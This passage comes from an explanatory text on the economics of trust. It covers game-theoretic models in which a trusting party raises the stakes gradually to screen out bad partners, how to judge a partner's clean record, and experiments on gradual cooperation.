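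In one of Kreps's examples, d = 0.9, c = 7 and half of all partners are good. Of the bad ones, 70 per cent have x = 3 and the rest have x = 25. The best schedule starts at about 0.30 and reaches full stakes in the sixth period. Partners with x = 3 betray her immediately, while those with x = 25 serve her until the stakes are full. She gets 3.12, which is less than she would get if all the bad partners were of the same kind, whichever kind that was, because a single schedule doesn't suit either kind very well when it has to cover both.

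Kreps also finds that, for a given c, she does worst against a bad partner whose x equals c. A less greedy partner is so reluctant to wait that she can raise the stakes steeply and still expose him at the start. A greedier one puts up with slower growth, so she can get good work out of him at higher stakes before he betrays her. Some people would rather not be involved, because they would lose whether they honoured her trust or betrayed it. She can screen them out by asking whether they want the job.

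### A doubtful rule for choosing between them

In Hua and Watson's example equilibria, where bad partners have values of x from 11.5 to 30, the growth rate also determines how small the trusting party can start. When the stakes grow by 0.9 per cent a period, all the bad partners betray in period 1, but the stakes must start at 0.77 or more to reach the maximum by period 30. When the stakes grow by 6.8 per cent, all the bad partners wait until period 30, and the stakes can start at about 0.15. The schedule that exposes bad partners early therefore starts with about five times as much at stake as the one that lets them wait.

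In a footnote, Hua and Watson say that if c is larger than every bad partner's x, the trusting party's favourite of these is the one in which all the bad partners betray in the first period. If c is smaller than every bad partner's x, she prefers the one in which they wait for the peak. Hua and Watson say they can show this but don't give the derivation. They add that it matches what Watson found for a single kind of bad partner in the paper on commitment.

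The claim about small c fits the algebra above, but the claim about large c does not. The least greedy bad partner has x = 11.5. If he prefers to betray in the first period, a good partner is worth at most 11.5 times the starting stakes to her. Good partners make up 38 per cent of the population, so they add at most 4.4 times the starting stakes to her expected payoff. With c above 30, the other 62 per cent reduce it by more than 18 times the starting stakes. She would do better to trust nobody, so this can't be her favourite equilibrium, or an equilibrium at all. The rule does hold in Kreps's model, where good conduct lowers the bad partner's payoff. For the game with z = 1, it is safer to treat the footnote as Hua and Watson's claim than as an established result.

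### The temptation to change the plan

The analysis so far assumes that the trusting party keeps to her schedule whatever happens. In the example with x = 20 and 30 per cent good partners, she would rather stop when period 18 arrives. Neither kind of partner betrays her before then, so she still thinks the chance that hers is good is 30 per cent, and going to full stakes means an expected loss of 4. The plan was worth 4.0 to her at the outset only because the good work came first and this loss was far off.

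A schedule that exposes bad partners early creates the opposite temptation, to jump straight to full stakes. Once the first period has passed without betrayal, she knows that her partner is good, and both would be better off without further periods at low stakes. But a bad partner can foresee the jump and will wait for it, as in the probation example, so the first period no longer exposes him. With x = 20, he waits unless the starting stakes are above 0.95, in which case she isn't really starting small.

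In Hua and Watson's example with betrayal at the peak, she would want to stall instead. Suppose she loses nothing from betrayal beyond the relationship itself (c = 0), which is the most favourable case for going ahead. Moving to full stakes in period 30 is worth 4.0 to her, because only the 38 per cent who are good will stay. If she repeats the stakes of period 29 and goes ahead a period later, she gets 0.94 from everyone now and the 4.0 a period later, or 4.6 in all. The same reasoning applies in the next period, but if she keeps stalling, the peak never comes and the bad partners have no reason to wait for it.

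A contract between the two of them may not be enough to hold her to her schedule, because after early exposure both sides would like to cancel it and no one else has an interest in enforcing it. Kreps suggests that an employer who deals with many workers over the years might follow her announced schedules to protect her reputation for keeping to them, though he concedes that readers may be sceptical. Someone who deals with a single important partner has no such reputation to protect.

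Watson's two papers differ on how quickly good and bad types separate. In his work on commitment, they separate quickly. Kreps describes the result as everything happening either right at the start or only at full scale. In the paper on renegotiation, a strong condition on what the partners might agree to change leaves a single equilibrium, in which the partners also start small but the types do not separate quickly.

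### A plan she has no wish to change

Hua and Watson look for schedules in the one-sided trust game that the trusting party would not want to revise in this way. At the start of any period, she may set different stakes for that period and then rejoin the original path at the point she would have reached anyway, at a later point, or one period before that point. Her partner goes along with the change if it is consistent with his incentives. Hua and Watson call an equilibrium alteration-proof if she never gains from any such change, including a jump or a stall.

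In an alteration-proof equilibrium, good partners never betray, and the stakes rise to the maximum as soon as the last bad partner has left. Until then, they grow at the critical rate of the greediest partner still there. Bad partners leave gradually. If too many left at once, a good partner would then want to jump ahead in the schedule, and if too few did, she would still face so many betrayals that she would want to stall. Several schedules satisfy these conditions when periods are long, but Hua and Watson prove that all converge to a single path as periods get shorter.

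This path ties the stakes to what she believes about her partner. In continuous time, let *v* be the value to her of the relationship from now on. If she stalls for a moment, she earns *a* per unit of time but loses *rv* per unit of time by postponing *v*, so she doesn't want to stall if *v* is at least *a/r*. For her not to want to jump, *v* must also stay below an upper limit. As the periods get shorter, the two limits converge, so *v* = *a/r*. The relationship is therefore worth as much to her as the current stakes would be if they lasted forever with a partner who never betrayed.

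Let h be the share of remaining partners who betray per unit of time. Each betrayal costs her ca and the value of the relationship, v. The return on v has to equal her current income, plus the growth in v, minus these losses:

rv = a + v′ − h(v + ca)

Here v′ is the rate at which v changes. Putting in v = a/r gives a′/a = (1 + rc)h, so the stakes grow at 1 + rc times the rate of betrayal. Let p be the current probability that the partner is good. Only bad partners leave, so p grows at rate h. The growth rate of the stakes is therefore 1 + rc times the growth rate of p, and since the stakes reach 1 when p does,

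a = p^(1 + rc)

Hua and Watson's differential equation for the stakes integrates to the same expression. With r = 0.1, it gives the following stakes.

| Probability that he is good | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The stakes stay close to the probability that her partner is good if betrayal does her little harm, and well below it if the harm is large. Even with c = 0 she starts small, at stakes equal to p, because a betrayal still ends a relationship that was useful to her.

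The bad partners' greed does not appear in the formula and affects only how long the stakes take to reach their maximum. Hua and Watson illustrate this with r = 0.1, c = 1 and bad partners spread evenly between an x of just over 10 and one of 30. If a third of all partners are good, the stakes start at 0.30 and, by their formulas, take about 83 periods to reach the maximum. If a fifth are good, the stakes start at 0.17 and take about 150 periods.

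If the greediest partners have an x of 60 instead of 30, and a third of partners are still good, the stakes again start at 0.30 but the climb takes only about 44 periods. Greedier partners are less willing to wait, so she can raise the stakes faster without encouraging them to wait. The climb is slowest at the end, when the only bad partners left have an x just above 10 and even very slow growth is enough to make them wait. If the values of x ran all the way down to the line between good and bad, she would never get rid of all the bad partners.

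Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar pattern in a different setting. One side has information, and the other acts on it and privately knows how far their interests conflict. If the possible conflict is large, stakes rise over time in the only equilibrium of the kind they study. The informed side shares everything it knows as long as the other side has always acted as the informed side wanted. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow. In the trust game, a larger temptation for bad partners also makes the stakes grow faster, but it doesn't change the initial stakes, which depend only on the share of bad partners in the population and on r and c.

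### What the freedom to revise costs her

The trusting party does worse when she is free to change her mind. In the earlier example, c = 10, d = 0.9, 30 per cent of partners are good and the bad ones have x = 20. With commitment, she started at 0.40, reached full stakes after 17 periods and expected to gain 4.0. If she can revise her plan at any moment and the bad partners' values of x are bunched closely around 20, she starts at 0.08, takes about 45 periods to reach full stakes and expects to gain only about 0.8. While the stakes are rising, about 2.7 per cent of the remaining partners betray her each period.

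The slow start is still much better for her than immediate full trust when betrayal would do her a lot of harm. With a third of partners good, r = 0.1 and c = 10, full trust from the first day would lose her 3.3, while the gradual path would gain her 1.1. With c = 1 the difference is much smaller, with immediate full trust gaining her 2.7 and the gradual path 3.0. Someone who would find a schedule even modestly burdensome to administer might as well do without one.

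The trusting party keeps to the gradual path, which may surprise readers who know the economics of monopoly pricing. A monopolist selling a durable good would like to start with a high price and lower it slowly. But if it can revise the price very often, its haste to reach the next group of buyers leads it to charge a low price from the beginning. By analogy, the trusting party might be expected to give up and start with high stakes. Hua and Watson give two reasons why she doesn't. She suffers a loss when a bad partner betrays her, whereas the monopolist still earns something when it sells too cheaply to an eager buyer. She also earns something from everyone who behaves while the stakes are low, but a monopolist with a high price earns nothing from the buyers who are holding out.

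It also matters who can revise the plan. Hua and Watson give that power only to the trusting party. If the partner had it instead, they find that the stakes would start higher and rise so that the trusting party expected to gain nothing until all the bad partners had gone. If a change needed both parties' consent, stalling would be harder, because no type of partner would welcome some of the stalls she wants. Jumping ahead would be as easy as when she decides alone, because every partner welcomes any jump she wants. So when both sides have a say, the more persistent danger is that they agree to speed things up.

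### However pessimistic she is

The formula a = p^(1 + rc) gives positive stakes for any positive p, so the value of the relationship, a/r, is also positive. Cooperation with good partners is therefore viable however few of them there are, as Hua and Watson found. This result depends on spreading out the betrayals. When z = 1, a schedule that exposed every bad partner in the first period would fail if the share of good partners were too low, as in the example with 30 per cent. On the gradual path, most bad partners do useful work for a while before they betray, and few betray at any one time.

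A viable relationship can still be worth very little. If 1 per cent of partners are good, with r = 0.1 and c = 10, the stakes start at 0.0001. If the bad partners have values of x close to 20, the stakes take about 184 periods to reach their full level. At the outset the relationship is worth 0.001 to her, compared with 10 for one with a partner she knows to be good. Any fixed expense of time or money, such as an hour spent drawing up the terms, would leave her worse off than not starting.

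The result also assumes that she can divide the stakes as finely as she likes. Suppose the smallest possible assignment has stakes of 0.1. With r = 0.1 and c = 10, the stakes on the path are smaller than that whenever she puts the chance that her partner is good below 32 per cent, so she can't follow it then. Some decisions can hardly be divided at all, such as a country's decision to hand over a secret code or a patient's decision to have an operation.

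She also has to notice a betrayal when it happens. The path relies on each bad partner leaving the relationship as soon as he betrays her, so that those who remain are better on average. If she misses some betrayals, she will keep raising the stakes for people who have already betrayed her, and a partner who expects to go unnoticed can betray her more than once.

The trusting party also has to control the schedule. If the stakes rise on their own, because the partner's business is expanding or his work is becoming more important, they may rise faster than the critical rate. The person receiving advice in Sobel's main model is in this position. The trusting party could then slow the rise only by withdrawing part of her trust, and only if that is possible.

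Even when all these conditions hold, trust may never start. If both sides expect her to entrust nothing from tomorrow on, even a good partner with x = 5 will betray today, so she is right not to trust him. Hua and Watson acknowledge that this outcome is also an equilibrium. They set it aside because she and every type of partner would be better off on the gradual path. That is a reason to expect them to settle on that path, but it doesn't prove that they will.

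### Outside information and other reasons to start small

The stakes depend on p, so the trusting party can shorten the slow start by learning something about her partner beforehand. With c = 1 and r = 0.1, a reference that raises p from 0.20 to 0.33 lifts the starting stakes from 0.17 to 0.30, even if it doesn't rule out the worst partners.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, reaches a very different conclusion for one-off contracts. In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower then either repays or lets a court seize her assets, whose value only she knew when she made the offer. One might expect all borrowers to offer the same rate, with those who have large assets repaying and those who have small assets defaulting, so that default reveals which type a borrower is.

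Li shows that this arrangement is not stable under a common restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer. A borrower who means to repay can offer a slightly lower rate, which saves her interest and makes her loan only a little smaller. Someone who means to default would never pay the interest, so the lower rate would only shrink his loan. The investor can therefore infer that whoever makes the offer will repay. Once honest borrowers make such offers, default no longer separates borrowers from one another, and Li finds that they all end up with the terms that suit the one with the fewest assets. Information about borrowers helps only if it rules out the worst case. With a credit rating, for example, each borrower gets the terms that suit the bottom of her band.

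The two models differ in who sets the terms. In Li's model, the party who may break the promise writes the contract, so the other party can learn something about her from it. In the trust game, the trusting party sets the stakes and learns about partners only from when they betray. The parties in Li's model also have no future dealings to lose. Li suggests that earlier work on repeated relationships found a larger role for private information either because of the repetition or because of how those papers choose among equilibria.

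Evidence from lending and investment is suggestive at best. Hua and Watson point to venture capitalists, who release money to a new company in stages. Their model predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before a public offering in industries that outsiders find hard to judge, and they cite two empirical studies consistent with this. *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships* (Hua, 2024) tests a related lending model on data from the US Small Business Administration. Repeat borrowers default less often, as one would expect if lenders had screened out the riskiest borrowers, and loans stall at a low level in downturns. But first-time borrowers get larger loans than repeat borrowers, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that lenders start small and build up.

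Stakes can also rise when nobody is worried about bad partners. *Relationship Building* (Halac, 2014) studies consultants and their clients, who often begin with safe, modest projects and move on to risky, lucrative ones. The model has no hidden good and bad types. The consultant may know better than the client how difficult a project is and may exaggerate the difficulty to charge more, while the consultant can't see how much effort the client puts in. Early on, the relationship isn't worth much to either side, so the prospect of losing it does little to stop the consultant from exaggerating. The client then has to threaten to leave whenever the consultant reports serious difficulties, even though the report may be true. Safe projects run into such difficulties less often, so they put the relationship at less risk. As the two invest in working together, the relationship becomes more valuable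 and they can take on riskier projects.

Halac suggests that the timing of breakups distinguishes her explanation from those based on hidden types. In her model, the risk of a breakup falls over time for a given type of project, though it may jump when the parties move to a riskier one. In Sobel's and Watson's models, she says, the risk typically rises until the types have separated. But on Hua and Watson's gradual path, it falls even though the types are still separating. The share of remaining partners who betray per period is (r − 1/x)/(1 + rc), where x is the value for the greediest partner remaining. With r = 0.1 and c = 1, that share is about 6 per cent when x is 30 and about 1 per cent when x has fallen to 11.5. A falling rate of breakups would therefore appear both in Halac's model, without any bad partners, and in a population where many bad partners are still waiting to betray.

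## Judging a clean record at small stakes

The person judging a partner often had no say in the stakes he has faced so far. A new manager inherits an employee with a file of small assignments, all done well, and has to decide whether to give him something important. A regulator with a list of promises that an AI developer has kept is in a similar position. The manager can see from the file what the employee did, but she also needs to know what a bad partner would have done in his place.

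Suppose that 50 of every 100 such employees are good partners with clean files and the other 50 are bad. If half of the bad ones have betrayed someone by now, the other 25 still have clean files, so 50 of the 75 clean files belong to good partners. If all the bad ones have waited, all 100 employees have clean files, and only 50 of them are good.

In general, let p be the probability that she gave him of being good before she opened the file, and let s be the share of bad partners who would still be behaving well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is good is now

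p/(p + (1 − p)s)

Let s be the share of bad partners who would also have a clean record. If she starts with a probability of 0.5 that her partner is good, a clean record raises it to 0.91 when s is 0.1 and to 0.67 when s is 0.5, but leaves it at 0.5 when s is 1. The formula doesn't include the length of the record, so a longer record helps only if more bad partners would have betrayed her in the extra periods. If 5 per cent of the remaining bad partners would have betrayed her in each period, 36 per cent are left after 20 periods, and the probability rises to 0.74. If all of them would have waited for higher stakes, it stays at 0.5 even after a hundred clean periods.

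Whether 0.67 is enough depends on what she could lose. With d = 0.9 and c = 10, she needs at least 0.5 before she goes to full stakes, as in the earlier example. With c = 40, she needs 0.8.

### What he expected at the time

To estimate s, she has to work out which bad partners would have found waiting worthwhile. That depends on how fast they expected the stakes to grow, by the waiting condition. Suppose the bad partners' values of x are spread evenly from 12 to 30, with z = 1 and d = 0.9, and they expected steady growth up to a peak still some way off. The table shows what she can conclude from a clean record, starting from 0.5.

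| Expected growth per period | Bad partners still behaving well (s) | Probability that he is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 6% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 7% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 8% | 1 | 0.50 |

With steady growth, everything she learns before the peak comes from the first period, because a bad partner who doesn't betray her in that period waits until the peak. At 6 per cent growth, the first clean period raises the probability that he is good to 0.65, and the next twenty don't change it. The first clean period at the peak would show whether he is good, but by then she has full stakes at risk.

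The table would look very different if the bad partners had lost something by behaving well. With z = −1, they would all have betrayed at the start even at 8 per cent growth, so a clean record, from which she learns nothing when z = 1, would be close to proof that her partner is good. That gain or loss should be measured against having no relationship at all. An employee who works unpaid overtime but earns a good salary still gains from behaving well, so his z is positive.

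The value of a clean record depends on how much the partner expected the stakes to grow, which may differ from how much they grew. Suppose an employee has done ten small jobs well, and then a colleague's sudden death puts him in charge of the whole department. If he expected to do small jobs indefinitely, a bad partner in his place would have betrayed long ago, so his record is still good evidence that he can be trusted. If he knew he was next in line, the same record is no evidence, because a bad partner would also have done the small jobs well while waiting for the promotion.

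The reverse case is a promotion that he expected but never got. He may have behaved well for years because he expected it, even though the stakes stayed flat. His record becomes informative when he learns that the promotion is off, since someone who was only waiting for it would then betray.

A rise in stakes counts as unforeseen only if the partner thought it very unlikely, since even a 1 per cent chance per period of a jump to full stakes can make a bad partner wait. The manager can look for signs of what the partner expected, such as a published plan, his predecessors' careers, or preparations that make sense only for larger work, like a supplier's half-empty new factory.

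Often she can't be sure what he expected, so she should average s over the possibilities. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he expected constant stakes (s = 0) and a 20 per cent chance that he expected a steep rise (s = 1), the average is 0.2, and a clean record raises her probability that he is a good partner from 0.5 to 0.83. In practice, therefore, she can't reach the certainty shown in the top row of the table.

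She may also be wrong about the range of x. In Hua and Watson's game, if a bad partner was supposed to betray her and didn't, she cannot tell him from a good one. A fixed penalty, such as the loss of a licence, can mislead her in the same way, because it may keep a bad partner honest at small stakes but do little to stop him at full stakes.

If a partner's previous manager followed the gradual path described earlier, on which the stakes always match her belief about him, a newcomer can infer that belief from the stakes. With r = 0.1 and c = 10, for example, a rise in the stakes from 0.11 to 0.25 means that the probability that he is good has risen from one third to one half, so half of the original bad partners have gone. But this works only if she raised the stakes because of what she learned about him, not because she was short of staff.

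### Small lapses

Most real records contain a few minor failures, such as a late delivery or a mistake in an invoice. These may not count against the partner, because a bad partner who is waiting for the peak has good reason to avoid them. On the doubling schedule worked out earlier, a partner with x = 20 expects 15.3 from the relationship if he betrays at the best moment, while a good partner expects 8.0. The bad partner therefore has nearly twice as much to lose if a slip could end the relationship.

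Suppose a partner is equally likely to be good or bad, and all bad partners are waiting for the stakes to peak. Over the time the record covers, a good partner has a 10 per cent chance of slipping by accident, and a bad one, being careful, has only a 2 per cent chance. A spotless record lowers the probability that the partner is good from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.98), or 0.48, while a single accidental lapse raises it from 0.5 to 0.83. If the same rates apply independently in each period, ten spotless periods lower it to 0.30.

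This deserves little weight, because whether bad partners would already have betrayed usually matters far more. If half of them would have, a spotless record at the original slip rates still raises the probability that he is good to 0.65, compared with 0.67 if nobody ever slipped. A bad partner who finds out that she distrusts a spotless record can also make a few harmless mistakes on purpose. Once he slips as often as good partners do, she learns nothing from whether he slips.

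A lapse does count against him if bad partners would commit it more often than good ones. That is likely if he profited from it, hid it, or had reason to think that no one would check. If 1 per cent of good partners and 5 per cent of bad ones would pad an expense claim, a padded claim lowers the probability that he is a good partner from 0.5 to 0.17. A lapse also deserves more suspicion if he has just heard that his contract won't be renewed than if it happened a year earlier, because a bad partner would no longer have a reason to be careful.

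Simply counting lapses leaves her open to manipulation. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers judge a firm by how often it has made an effort and how often it has slacked. They wrongly assume that an opportunistic firm makes an effort with the same probability every time. If customers don't trust it at first, a patient firm works hard until they do. After that, it slacks when its record allows and works when one more failure would lose their trust, so its record stays just good enough for them to trust it forever. A manager who promotes anyone with at least 95 per cent of jobs done properly invites the same behaviour, especially if she doesn't ask which jobs make up the other 5 per cent.

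### When the partner changes

So far the partner's motives have stayed the same, but they can change if, for example, an employee falls into debt or a supplier gets new owners. Suppose she was 95 per cent sure ten periods ago that her partner was good, and has learned nothing since. If a good partner has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad in each period, and bad ones never reform, she should now be only 78 per cent sure.

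A partner who knows that people allow for such changes may also behave differently. In *Public trust and government betrayal*, Phelan (2006) models households that decide each period whether to produce. The government then either takes a fixed tax or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always takes only the tax, while an opportunistic one does whichever suits it. From time to time one type replaces the other without households seeing it.

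With a 20 per cent tax, an opportunistic government can get five times as much by confiscating as by taxing, like the partner with x = 5 in the trust game. If types never changed and d were 0.9, it would imitate a trustworthy government forever, because one confiscation would reveal its type and nobody would produce again.

That equilibrium no longer holds once types can change. If households expected every opportunist to keep behaving well, a confiscation wouldn't lower their expectations of the future, so an opportunist might as well confiscate. But if they expected every opportunist to confiscate, one clean period would convince them that a trustworthy government had taken over. An opportunist that had just betrayed them, and so had little left to seize, would then behave for one period to win their trust. Phelan shows that an opportunist therefore randomises between behaving and confiscating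 for a while after each betrayal, and trust recovers gradually.

The table shows the results for an invented case with a 20 per cent tax and d = 0.9. In each period, each type has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by the other. A household that produces gains as much if it pays the tax as it loses if the government confiscates.

| Clean periods since the last confiscation | Probability that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates |
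|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 51% |
| 1 | 3% | 41% | 52% |
| 2 | 7% | 58% | 54% |
| 3 | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| 4 | 29% | 87% | 71% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or more | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the first five rows, households become more confident in their government, but the overall chance of a confiscation stays at 50 per cent. As trust grows, an opportunist becomes more likely to confiscate, which exactly offsets the higher chance that the government is trustworthy. Mailath and Samuelson observe that, in a simplified version of the model, a player who has long worked on his reputation is as likely to exploit it as one who has just begun.

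After five clean periods, every household produces. Trust can't rise further, so an opportunist has nothing more to gain by waiting and confiscates for certain, like a bad partner at a plateau. If the next period is also clean, households know the government was trustworthy in that period. However long the record grows, they can't be more than 99 per cent sure that the government is still trustworthy, because it may have changed since.

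Phelan proves that this pattern appears for any nonzero chance of a change, however small. The proof covers equilibria in which everyone's behaviour depends only on what households currently believe about the government. Phelan also describes another equilibrium, which requires a patient enough government. Households refuse to produce for a fixed time, then all produce. From then on even an opportunist behaves well, because a confiscation would restart the wait. So whether betrayal or lasting good conduct follows a clean record can depend on which equilibrium the households and government are in.

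The model roughly matches three things Phelan says about real governments. Those that break their promises do so erratically, regain trust only slowly, and are more likely than others to break their promises again. The model doesn't explain why trust sometimes falls before a betrayal. Phelan suspects that it would if households could see how badly the government needed money.

### When the record is short

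A record can also mislead because it doesn't go back far enough. Credit files often leave out old defaults, and many customers read only the latest reviews. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market where newcomers see only the last few periods of a long-lived partner's conduct. An opportunist gradually wins more trust, even from people who know he is an opportunist. Those people profit while the trust grows, at the expense of later arrivals who don't know. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a "reputation bubble".

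Mailath and Samuelson explain how the cycle works in an earlier version of the model. While newcomers can see a partner's past betrayal, they know he is an opportunist. They can still reasonably trust him a little, because he wants the betrayal to be no longer visible and may behave well until then. Once they see only clean periods, they can't tell him from an honest partner. He then betrays at once, and the cycle starts again.

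They also give a small example, based on Liu's work, in which each customer sees only what a firm did in the previous period. An opportunistic firm always cheats after a clean period and behaves well half the time after cheating, so it has a clean record in one period out of three. If half of all firms are honest, a customer who sees a clean record can be 75 per cent sure the firm is honest, so she is right to trust it. But an opportunist with a clean record is certain to cheat her, while one that has just cheated someone else is only 50 per cent likely to.

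In the full model of Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), customers can pay to look further back. Because they save money by checking only recent history, the firm builds up its reputation until its past misconduct is older than anything they will pay to see, and only then exploits that reputation.

The partner may even choose what goes into the record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies strangers who meet at random and decide which signals about their past to disclose. Those who live long enough hardly ever cooperate. Someone who can withhold bad signals can defect without damaging his record, so he has a reason to cooperate only when doing so would improve that record enough to matter. His prospects can improve only so far, so over a long life such periods make up a negligible share.

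Betrayals missing from the file affect the calculation in the same way as bad partners who wait. Suppose 80 per cent of bad partners have betrayed someone by now, but only half of those betrayals appear in the file. Then 60 per cent of bad partners have clean files, and a clean file raises the probability that a partner is good from 0.5 to only 0.63. If the file were complete, the probability would rise to 0.83.

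### Questions to ask about a clean record

- How fast did he expect the stakes to grow? If he expected them to stay flat, his good conduct is strong evidence. If he expected a steep rise, it is weak evidence, even if the rise never came.
- What did keeping his word cost him? It is better evidence if a bad partner would have been worse off behaving well than walking away.
- Would a betrayal have shown up? Find out who kept the record, how far back it goes and whether he could leave things out.
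- How far away was the peak? Good conduct after he believed that the stakes had stopped rising is worth more than any amount of it on the way up.
- Could his aims have changed? After a change of owners, leaders or finances, give less weight to everything that came before.

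## What experiments have found

A manager looking at a partner's clean record can only estimate how many bad partners would have behaved just as well, but experimenters can count them because they decide which players stand to gain from betrayal.

### How fast the stakes rise

Baghirov and Giritligil (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, ran an online experiment with 80 people, half of them employers and half agents. A pair could work together for up to three periods. At the start of each period, the employer either hired the agent or ended the relationship. If she hired him, the computer drew green or blue with equal probability, and the agent saw the draw and picked a colour. In the first period, she gained 10 if his pick matched the draw and lost 20 if it didn't.

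One agent in ten had the same payoffs as the employer, which made him a good partner. The other nine gained 10 by picking blue and lost 20 by picking green, whatever the draw. Employers knew these proportions and saw both colours at the end of each period. Everyone played 15 of these games, changing partners after each one.

A bad agent could betray his employer only when the computer drew green. Betrayal then earned him 10, while good conduct lost him 20. In the notation of the trust game, x = 1, z = −2 and d = 1, so under the waiting condition he should wait if the stakes more than triple each period. Baghirov and Giritligil ran four sessions, one each with stakes that stayed constant, doubled, tripled and quadrupled.

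| Stakes each period | Bad agents who behaved well in period 1 after a green draw | Share in equilibrium | Chance that an agent who did so is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 10% | 0% | 53% |
| double | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| triple | 49% | 89% | 18% |
| quadruple | 81% | 89% | 12% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the observed shares, starting from the 10 per cent of agents who were good. The faster the stakes grew, the more bad agents waited. In equilibrium some bad agents already wait when the stakes double, because one who keeps his job may get a harmless blue draw next and stay on for another period. In the last period no bad agent picked green, at any growth rate.

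After seeing an agent match a green draw in the first period, employers put the chance that he was good at 43 per cent on average. Baghirov and Giritligil expected this figure to be higher where bad agents had less reason to behave well, but found no such trend. That estimate is a little low for constant stakes and more than three times too high for stakes that quadruple. The employers were right to treat good conduct as evidence that the agent was good, but they seem to have ignored how much the schedule of stakes encouraged bad agents to behave well.

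Employers were also surprisingly forgiving. They rehired an agent 65 per cent of the time after he picked blue on a green draw, even though this proved he was bad. Some may have enjoyed the gamble. Others wrongly believed that a second green draw in a row was unlikely, so they saw little risk in rehiring a bad agent, who does no harm when the draw is blue.

Baghirov and Giritligil compared employers' earnings by running simulations with the strategies that the players had used. Employers earned more when the stakes doubled or quadrupled than when they stayed constant. In theory, tripling should have been best, but its advantage over constant stakes was not statistically significant until they excluded people with extreme attitudes to risk, and it was weak even then. Each growth rate was tested in only one session of 20 people, with nine bad agents, so differences between the people in each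 session may explain some of the results. They are unlikely to explain all of the rise from 10 to 81 per cent, because it is so large.

### When most of the stakes come last

The experimenters in that study gave the agents their motives. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, let people act on their own motives. They had 110 students in Wisconsin play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In their version, each player either took some points for himself or gave his partner three times as many. Both chose at the same time, saw the result and then played a second and final stage.

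In each game, a player could take a total of 10 points over two stages, and the computer split those points between the stages at random. Each student played 20 games, never with the same partner twice. A pair earned 20 points together if neither player gave anything and 60 if both always gave.

| Share of the stakes in stage 2 | Players who gave in stage 1 | Players who gave in stage 2 | Joint earnings |
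|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Players cooperated most often when 80 per cent of the stakes were in the second stage, but they earned most at 60 per cent. Many of the extra cooperative choices at the steeper splits were worth very little. When 90 per cent of the stakes were in the second stage, 78 per cent of players gave in the first stage, but this added only about 3 points to a pair's earnings. The same rate of giving in the second stage would have added another 28.

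A selfish player's reasoning here resembles the waiting condition. With 5 points in each stage, he gives up 5 now in the hope of receiving 15 later, which pays only if giving raises the chance that his partner will give in the second stage by more than about 33 percentage points. With 1 point in the first stage and 9 in the second, he gives up 1 in the hope of 27, and an increase of 4 percentage points is enough. A steeper split therefore leads a larger number of selfish players to give at first, so giving reveals less about who is selfish. Of those who gave in the first stage, at most a third can have given again in the second when the split was even, and at most a tenth when 90 per cent of the points were in the second stage.

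In 232 games, something was at stake in both stages and both players gave during the first. Both gave again in the second stage in only 26 of these games, while one player did in 79 and neither did in 127.

Some of the players who stopped giving were not opportunists. Andreoni and Samuelson assume that many people will cooperate if they are confident enough that their partner will too. Both players moved at once, so such a person might have kept his points in the second stage for fear that his partner would do the same. In the trust game the partner moves second and has no such fear, so this experiment probably overstates how many people would betray trust at the peak. Still, when the computer put all the stakes in one stage, only 10 to 13 per cent of players gave anything in it.

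### Learning to start small

Andreoni and colleagues repeated the experiment with one change. Before each game, both players said how they wanted to split the stakes, and the computer used one of the two answers at random. Forty-four people played 20 games each, and another 22 played 40 each.

The best split hardly changed. Pairs again earned most with 60 per cent of the stakes in the second stage, and a curve fitted to all the results put the best share for that stage at about 66 per cent. But people didn't find this split at first. In the shorter sessions, 61 per cent of players put more than half of the stakes in the first stage, on average, over their first six games. Over the last six, only 36 per cent did, while 54 per cent put more in the second. In the longer session, the proportion who started small rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

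The players' choices moved slowly towards the best split. The average share of the stakes they put in the second stage rose from about 46 to 56 per cent in the shorter sessions, and from 50 to 62 per cent in the longer one. These figures leave out players who wanted all the stakes in one stage. Many players needed a dozen or more games to learn to start small.

Over the last ten games, players who could choose how to split the stakes between stages earned about 10 per cent more than those in the original experiment, partly because the computer's random splits had often been poor. But even at similar splits, with between 40 and 60 per cent of the stakes in the second stage, pairs earned 19 per cent more if a player had chosen the split than if the computer had. At more lopsided splits, who chose made no significant difference.

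People who ask for a balanced split may simply be more cooperative, but their partners may also take the request as a good sign. Andreoni and colleagues looked for evidence of this second effect in cases where a player saw a split other than his own and so knew what his partner had asked for. In the last ten games, players who had asked for a balanced split and learned that their partner had too were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate at first than players whose partner had asked for a different kind of split. Over all the games, this effect was close to zero, and players who learned that both had asked for a lopsided split were 12 points less likely to cooperate.

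A trusting party may learn something from the schedule her partner proposes, but a bad partner can propose a modest schedule as easily as a good one can. Andreoni and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which every type of player asks for the same split, so the other player learns nothing from the request.

### When nobody gains from betrayal

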